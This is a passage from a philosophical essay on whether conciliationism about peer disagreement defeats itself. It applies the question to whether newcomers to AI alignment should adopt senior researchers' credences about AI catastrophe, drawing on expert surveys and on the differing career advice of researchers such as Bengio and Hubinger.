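Pittard might redefine deference in reasoning as not relying on a premise more than your peer does. Ruth could then give conciliatory reasoning a weight of 0.7, which would make her confidence in the rule 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.9. That would still be a loss of confidence, and any loss is enough for Elga's argument to apply again.

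These sums use the weighted average that Christensen found odd. But as Blessenohl points out, anyone who rejects such averaging altogether doesn't need a self-exemption. The example of the book is a stronger objection, because it concerns the reason people had for conciliating at all. It doesn't refute Elga's argument about consistency, though. If the objection and the argument are both right, Ruth has evidence-based reason to doubt her rule but can't do so consistently, which is close to the conflict that Christensen describes.

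### Following a view without believing it

The self-exemption would be unnecessary if conciliationism were coherent without it. In *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, Littlejohn (2020) argues that although nobody can buy only toaster X and also buy only toaster Y, anyone can suspend judgement on conciliationism while continuing to conciliate on other questions. He cites the nineteenth-century jurist John Austin's remark that no sound utilitarian expects a lover to kiss his mistress with an eye to the common good. Just as the lovers can serve the common good without thinking about it, a person can conciliate without having any opinion on conciliationism.

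Elga had already replied, in his long note, that a shift in confidence calls for a change of method. Littlejohn finds two readings of this. It might mean that whenever your confidence shifts, you ought to follow a different method. That can't be right, because if you shifted for foolish reasons and your old method was sound, you ought to keep following it. Or it might mean only that you ought not to combine the shift with your old method, which you could comply with by not shifting. So Elga must also show that Ruth ought to shift, on the grounds that her colleagues' dissent makes it rational for her to favour a rival view.

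Littlejohn argues that Elga can't hold both this and the level-connection principle. If the requirements of rationality are fixed regardless of what anyone thinks about them, and conciliationism is one of them, then the level-connection principle makes it irrational for Ruth to believe that she ought to follow a rival method. Elga can't assume otherwise without assuming that conciliationism is false. If the requirements instead vary with what people rationally believe about them, then there was never a fixed conciliatory rule to refute, or a fixed rule requiring Ruth to follow her evidence towards a rival.

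A numerical example shows the same tension. Suppose you need a probability of at least 0.8 to believe a claim, and your evidence makes it 0.9 probable that the claim reaches that level. By a result that Littlejohn takes from the philosopher Kevin Dorst, you can infer only that the claim's probability is at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. You could therefore have enough evidence to believe that you have enough evidence for the claim, and still not have enough. So a rule to believe what your evidence supports can conflict with a rule to make your beliefs match your beliefs about the evidence. It would be a mistake to assume both rules when arguing that a third is incoherent.

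This reply works better for full belief, which is how Littlejohn states conciliationism, than for credences. Ruth can suspend judgement on conciliationism without believing any rival, but she can't lower her credence in it without raising her credence that it is false. The reply is also fairly close to Elga's exemption, because if conciliationism is true and the requirements of rationality are fixed in the way Littlejohn describes, no amount of expert opposition could make it rational for her to believe a rival.

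Knoks, in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*, approaches the problem with a formal model. You believe in free will and in conciliationism. Your friend Milo, a metaphysician, disputes free will, and your friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, disputes conciliationism. Knoks represents your reasoning in default logic, which allows you to draw conclusions that further information can cancel. You might infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird, for example, and withdraw this on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Put informally, the model has three kinds of rule:

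1. If your best reasoning supports a claim, accept the claim.
2. If a peer disputes a claim, stop relying on your reasoning about it.
3. If conciliationism is correct, you may use rule 2.

With only the first two rules, you end up accepting neither free will nor conciliationism. This is consistent, though it looks odd because you give way to Milo on grounds you no longer accept. Adding rule 3 creates a loop. If you accept conciliationism, you can use rule 2 and set aside your reasoning for conciliationism. But then you no longer accept conciliationism, so you can't use rule 2, and your reasoning for conciliationism applies again. As a result, no set of rules is stable. In this logic, a claim follows if every stable set supports it, so when there are no stable sets, every claim follows trivially.

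The model fails exactly where Christensen's diagnosis would predict, when your use of the rule depends on your accepting it. Knoks responds by using abstract argumentation theory, a method for working out which competing arguments win. He argues that conciliationism then gives consistent advice. When it tells you to abandon conciliationism but still give way to Milo, he uses degrees of confidence to explain why that is reasonable. A formal model can show that such advice is consistent, but whether it is rational to follow a rule you doubt is a philosophical question. Knoks's answer to that question is close to Littlejohn's.

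### No hope, or more hope

Even if conciliationism is coherent, its defenders may not be entitled to believe it while respected peers reject it. In 2009 Christensen was relaxed about this, suggesting that philosophers could keep arguing for the view and hope for a consensus that would make it rational to believe. By 2013 he thought he had underestimated the problem, because Elga's argument depends only on a possible disagreement and would still apply after any consensus.

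In *No Hope for Conciliationism* (2024), Dixon disputes the assumption that consensus might come. He sets Elga's charge of inconsistency aside and starts from a simpler argument: peers who disagree about a claim should suspend judgement on it, peers disagree about conciliationism, and so they should suspend judgement on conciliationism. He then argues that no defence is likely to help:

1. If an argument adequately defends conciliationism, epistemic peers do not dispute its reasoning or premises.
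2. Epistemic peers almost certainly do dispute them.

Any defence therefore almost certainly fails. Dixon only needs to show that a defence is controversial, not that it is mistaken. Elga's, for instance, depends on the contested claim that fundamental methods must exempt themselves. Because philosophers so rarely agree, Dixon expects the controversy to last. He thinks we should disbelieve a theory that we will almost certainly never be justified in believing.

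In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, published in *Episteme*, Martin Justin (2025) finds the second premise convincing, even in a stronger version on which some peers believe the defence and others believe it is false. He rejects the first premise. If conciliating means averaging credences rather than suspending judgement, a defence can survive some opposition. If eight peers give it a credence of 0.8 and two give it 0.1, for instance, the average is 0.66. Justin thinks that with most peers favourable and only a few strongly opposed, the average might even be high enough to warrant belief.

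Whether opinion about conciliationism is spread like this is an empirical question, and Justin gives no figures. His reply also doesn't answer Elga, because a conciliationist whose confidence in her view is 0.66 has already lost enough to trigger the inconsistency argument. But Dixon's case has a similar weakness, since Justin disputes its first premise, and a conciliationist who counts him and Dixon as peers should not be confident of that premise either.

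## Whether the argument reaches advice to defer on AI risk

Suppose a newcomer to alignment follows the rule of adopting senior researchers' credences on alignment questions. She has worked through the arguments herself and puts the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe at 0.05. A senior researcher puts it at 0.30, so under her rule she should move to 0.30. She then asks him how newcomers should form their beliefs, and he says that they should trust their own estimates. If that counts as an alignment question too, she should also adopt his answer, which takes her back to 0.05. Her rule therefore requires both numbers, much as the magazine in Elga's example recommended two different toasters.

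Following him only part of the way doesn't remove the conflict. If she gives his estimate 80% of the weight, she moves to

0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25.

But if she is also 80% confident that he is right about trusting her own estimate, and weights the two pieces of advice accordingly, she gets

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.09.

The conflict arises only if her rule covers how newcomers should form their beliefs, and only if the researchers she follows reject the rule. Published advice is mixed. Nanda was happy to borrow beliefs from people who had thought about the issues for longer, while MATS told its scholars not to defer to their mentors. But her conversation with the senior researcher is realistic. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), by an alignment researcher who writes as tsvibt and has mentored newcomers in several programmes, describes newcomers going around workshops asking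 established experts what is important. He tried to make them see that they were adopting a consensus to defer to, but never really worked out how.

### Limiting the rule to AI

The simplest repair is to limit the rule to questions about AI, such as how likely a catastrophe is or whether a training method will work. How beginners should form beliefs is a question about learning and evidence, so the rule doesn't require her to defer to the senior researcher on it, and she stays at 0.30. The limit is reasonable because ten years of alignment research make someone a better judge of alignment without obviously improving their judgment about deference.

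A rule that covers every topic can't be limited in this way. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) defends such a rule, which says that you should almost always give your own convictions no more weight than those of one other peer. Lewis was writing for the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which overlap with the alignment community, and he considers the objection that his view defeats itself. He estimates that only a minority of epistemologists and of his more intelligent friends hold conciliatory views, so a modest person should apparently defer to the majority and stop being modest.

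He replies that the critics may only mean that people are entitled to stand firm, not that standing firm makes them more accurate. He admits that this reply is limited, because people also disagree about whether accuracy is all that matters. Like Christensen, he adds that other views face the problem too, and he thinks that those which escape it, such as the view that we should ignore disagreement altogether, tend to be the least plausible.

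He settles for a clause he calls inelegant: "Be modest, save for meta-epistemic norms about modesty itself." This is much the same as Elga's exemption, and Blessenohl's charge of arbitrariness applies to it too. The newcomer doesn't need the clause, because her rule only concerned AI. A later summary of the essay, *In defence of epistemic modesty distillation*, leaves out the details of the objection, partly because they "felt quite philosophical".

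Limiting the rule works less well if the senior researcher's advice rests on a claim about AI. He might tell her to trust her own estimate because nobody in the field, himself included, has the evidence to make a good one. This is an opinion about alignment research, where he is the expert, so under the limited rule she should still adopt it. Once she does, she has little reason to prefer his 0.30 to her own estimate.

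Gausselin's *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* examines cases like this, building on an example by Thomas Mulligan. Tom and Jimmy spend a summer studying whether internalism, a theory in epistemology, is true. Tom concludes that it is false, but Jimmy thinks it is true. Tom has good reason to consider Jimmy his peer, so he suspends judgement. The next day Jimmy tells Tom that he isn't Tom's intellectual equal and that Tom can ignore his opinions. If Tom's credence that they are peers was 0.9 and Jimmy's is 0.1, averaging takes Tom to 0.5. Tom then no longer believes that Jimmy is his peer, so he has lost his reason for suspending judgement about internalism.

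According to Gausselin, conciliationism now has incompatible implications for what Tom should do. Jimmy is in fact a peer, so Tom should suspend judgement on internalism. But Tom should no longer believe that Jimmy is a peer, so he should go back to rejecting internalism. Elga's exemption doesn't help, because it only lets Tom be dogmatic about conciliationism. Tom can't sensibly be dogmatic about whether Jimmy is as good a judge as he is, because that is an empirical matter and can change when Jimmy has been drinking. Adding a rule for choosing between rules doesn't help either, because Tom is following the same rule throughout and is only unsure whether it applies.

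The problem carries over to choosing experts. If the senior researcher says that he is no better placed than the newcomer, her rule tells her both to adopt his 0.30 and to stop treating him as someone whose credences she should adopt. But she can avoid this by weighing his two statements together. On Elga's account of partial deference, she should ask how likely he is to be right, given that they disagree and that he has disclaimed any advantage. If the disclaimer lowers her figure from 80% to 60%, she moves to

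0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20

and stays there. Knoks made a related point about Mulligan's original case, noting that the same oddity arises whenever somebody tells you something that implies he is unreliable. Gausselin finds this reasonable as a reply to Mulligan, but thinks that the incompatible instructions remain when there is a second dispute, like the one about internalism. That seems right if what Tom should do depends on whether Jimmy really is a peer, which Tom can be rationally mistaken about. It is less clear if it depends on how probable Tom's whole evidence makes it, including what Jimmy said about himself.

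### Treating the rule as provisional

The newcomer could also keep her rule broad but follow it only as long as her general way of judging evidence recommends it. Elga's result concerns fundamental methods, which no other method governs, so it would not apply to her rule. She would trust senior researchers the way Ruth trusts the office radar. When the senior researcher tells her to trust her own estimate, she considers this along with his record and his reasons, then keeps or drops the rule. Her estimate might be 0.30 before the conversation and 0.05 after it, but nothing requires her to hold both at once.

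In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, tsvibt recommends a similar attitude, which he calls giving people stewardship of your judgements rather than authority over them. You let someone decide what you think about a topic, but you track how well they handle it and keep the right to take the decision back. If you can't assess someone's arguments about the origin of a virus, you can still notice that their earlier arguments turned out to be wrong or that their credentials are fake.

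She then needs a way to decide whom to trust. A beginner usually can't judge researchers by their technical work, so she asks other people who is reliable, and then has to decide which of those people to believe. He lists "How should we defer about who to defer to?" among his open problems. If she only ever believed whomever her current advisers recommend, the original conflict could return, because they might recommend that she believe nobody. At some point she has to rely on her own judgement. Even Gregory Lewis grants that a modest person needs some starting beliefs about who counts as an expert on what, though she can revise them later.

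If Elga is right, whatever a person ultimately relies on must support itself, whether or not that person defers to others. So his argument gives people who defer on AI risk no special reason to stop. It does rule out deference as a fundamental method, but people who advise beginners to defer at first are not recommending that.

### Betting on Alice and working on something else

There may be no conflict if the senior researcher was talking about how to do research rather than what to believe. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah has an example, which he repeated in a reply to Nanda. Bob wants to enter the field and asks Alice, an expert whose judgement he trusts, what would be most valuable to work on. She says "probably robustness of neural networks", meaning roughly how reliably they behave in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Alice has a detailed picture of how AI could go wrong and what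 might prevent it, but she has to compress it into a word or phrase. If Bob starts a robustness project straight away, he will probably improve a different kind of robustness from the one she had in mind, and the result will be useless for alignment.

Shah thinks Bob should first work out how solving robustness would reduce the risk. Bob might then conclude that impact regularisation, which discourages AI systems from having large side effects, is more valuable. Alice has more experience, so if Bob had to bet on which of them was right, he should probably bet on her. But he has to choose what to work on, and since he doesn't share her understanding of robustness, he has perhaps a 1% chance of making valuable progress on it, compared with 50% for impact regularisation. Progress on robustness would have to be 50 times as valuable to make up the difference, and it probably isn't. So Bob should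 work on impact regularisation, even though he still thinks Alice is more likely to be right. Shah advises beginners doing research to look to senior researchers for questions to think about, not conclusions to adopt. He adds that if Alice were available to mentor Bob, working on her agenda would probably have more direct impact than either project.

This advice is compatible with deferring to Alice in belief. Shah takes no position on whether deference or independent thought leads to truer opinions, because he thinks the question is mostly irrelevant to doing good research. So if the senior researcher meant what Shah means, the newcomer can have a credence of 0.30 and still do research based on the understanding that gave her 0.05. Gregory Lewis would call 0.05 her "credence by my lights" and 0.30 her credence all things considered. He quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks that economists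 like him should reach their own conclusions about economic models but should carry out the consensus policy if made dictator.

A comment on *Ingroup deference*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, warns about choosing plans with borrowed credences. Suppose you think your new plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100. If you average the probabilities and the payoffs separately, the plan seems worth 0.5 × $550 = $275. If you instead give each complete outlook half of your confidence, it is worth 0.5 × $900 + 0.5 × $10 = $455. The first figure is too low because it leaves out the link between probability and payoff. If you are right, the plan is both more likely to work and more profitable. Bob could make the same mistake if he borrowed Alice's probabilities without the rest of her outlook.

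Shah's distinction is less useful to people who don't do research. Nanda broadly accepted Shah's point but said that he had also been writing for people in policy and operations, and for those still deciding whether to join the field. A policy adviser who tells a minister how likely a catastrophe is has to give a number, and if she follows the senior researcher's advice about trusting her own estimate, that number will be 0.05. Shah suggested that people in these roles need only understand the arguments well enough to respond sensibly to new questions. That is a much lower standard than being able to produce a better estimate than the experts.

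tsvibt's advice in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) goes further than Shah's. He warns mentors not to recommend deferring to a particular person about a key question, because the mentee will learn that the question is one to defer on, and that lesson is probably wrong. He wants researchers to doubt the background beliefs that determine what they investigate, since people often go years without questioning them. These are beliefs about AI, so his advice isn't only about choosing projects. But it is meant for people trying to solve the hardest technical problems, and he considers it normal and necessary to defer on many other questions.

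He also gives a reason that applies to anyone who wants accurate beliefs. In *Dangers of deference* (2022), he argues that people who borrow an opinion don't get the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't update it correctly on new evidence. A newcomer who has copied 0.30 doesn't know whether a successful new training method should lower it to 0.29 or 0.10. This is a good reason for her to learn the senior researcher's arguments, but it doesn't show that her own 0.05 is more accurate today.

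### When the experts disagree

Her rule also has to specify which experts to follow. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major conferences. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave 5% for AI causing extinction or something similarly severe. When the question was specifically about humanity losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer was 10%. That is odd, because losing control is only one way for AI to cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome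 itself. Someone adopting the experts' credence in 2022 could have arrived at 5% or 10%, depending on which question she looked up. The newcomer in the example started at 5%, so she would not have needed to change her credence if she had used the first figure.

These respondents were AI researchers in general. Alignment specialists may well know more about the risk, but they may also have chosen the field because they already thought the risk was high. In the comments on *Large epistemological concerns I should maybe have about EA*, one participant considers effective altruists and rationalists the best expert group on the subject, more or less by default, because others have thought about it so much less, but agrees that some self-selection is almost certain. Gregory Lewis discusses a similar problem with philosophers of religion. Most of them believe in God, unlike most other philosophers,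 and he discounts their support for theism because believers are more likely to take up the subject.

The experts also disagree about what to do. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded researchers to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He argued that their safety work wasn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He granted that there are real reasons to stay, such as better access to information and resources.

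Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at one of those companies, Anthropic. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over the risk of extinction, Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. According to Nolan, he put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he was still working there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had moved in the opposite direction from the one Bengio recommends. He left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he had led a team that investigated AI risk, to help design the character of Anthropic's models, and explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025).

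Bengio and Hubinger both take the risk of extinction very seriously, so a newcomer could adopt either man's view of it and still not know whether to take a job at Anthropic. That depends partly on values, since Bengio thinks no risk of catastrophe is acceptable. It also depends on whether she would reduce the risk more from inside a company or from outside, and on this question her rule gives conflicting answers. She can take into account that both men have an interest in the matter. Hubinger works for Anthropic, while Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI, and his letter is partly a recruiting appeal. Christensen's Independence principle allows her to use these facts because she can know them without assessing the men's arguments about AI.

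### How many opinions are there?

If the experts' errors were independent, she could deal with much of their disagreement by averaging. Gregory Lewis points out that the average of ten independent guesses has an expected error about a third as large as that of a single guess, and that with a hundred guesses it is a tenth as large. But when errors are correlated, extra opinions help much less. If any two experts' errors have the same correlation ρ, averaging n experts is only as good as averaging

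n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, chosen only for illustration, ten experts are worth about 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth about 3.3. Adding more experts barely helps after that, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ.

Deference increases the correlation through the double counting that worried Nanda. Lewis gives an example in which Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, and Beatrice moves to 0.6 after hearing from Adam. Charlie, whose own credence is 0.4, then averages it with theirs and gets 0.6. He should have got about 0.53, the average of the three original credences, but he counted Adam's one and a half times. In *Dangers of deference*, tsvibt adds that the double counting gets worse when people choose whom to defer to based on whom others defer to.

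He thinks something like this has happened in alignment. In *The problem of graceful deference* he calls Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI risk, the best strategic thinker on the subject. But he also thinks the people who followed Yudkowsky put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. He calls this a correlated failure caused by deference. One reply was that the mistakes were obvious at the time, and that anybody planning a career in the field could have become expert enough to see them. It is hard to say how much weight Yudkowsky's opinion deserves. Another writer tried to work this out in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, and later wrote that a second version should either defend more explicitly its overall claim about how much to defer to him or drop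 that claim.

Shared sources don't always mean shared errors. If fifty researchers read the same argument and each checked it carefully, the argument has had fifty fairly independent checks. If they all accepted a premise because Yudkowsky did, only he has checked it. A newcomer can't tell from their credences alone which of these happened, so she needs to ask how they arrived at them. *Tools for deferring gracefully* recommends that people make this easier by naming their sources and giving the probability they held before taking others' views into account.

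The senior researcher may have partly borrowed his 0.30 from others, in which case the newcomer should give it less weight. He might also have meant his advice to trust her own estimate as a request to report it. If she tells other people 0.30, they will count his opinion twice, so she should tell them 0.05 and explain that she believes the probability is higher.
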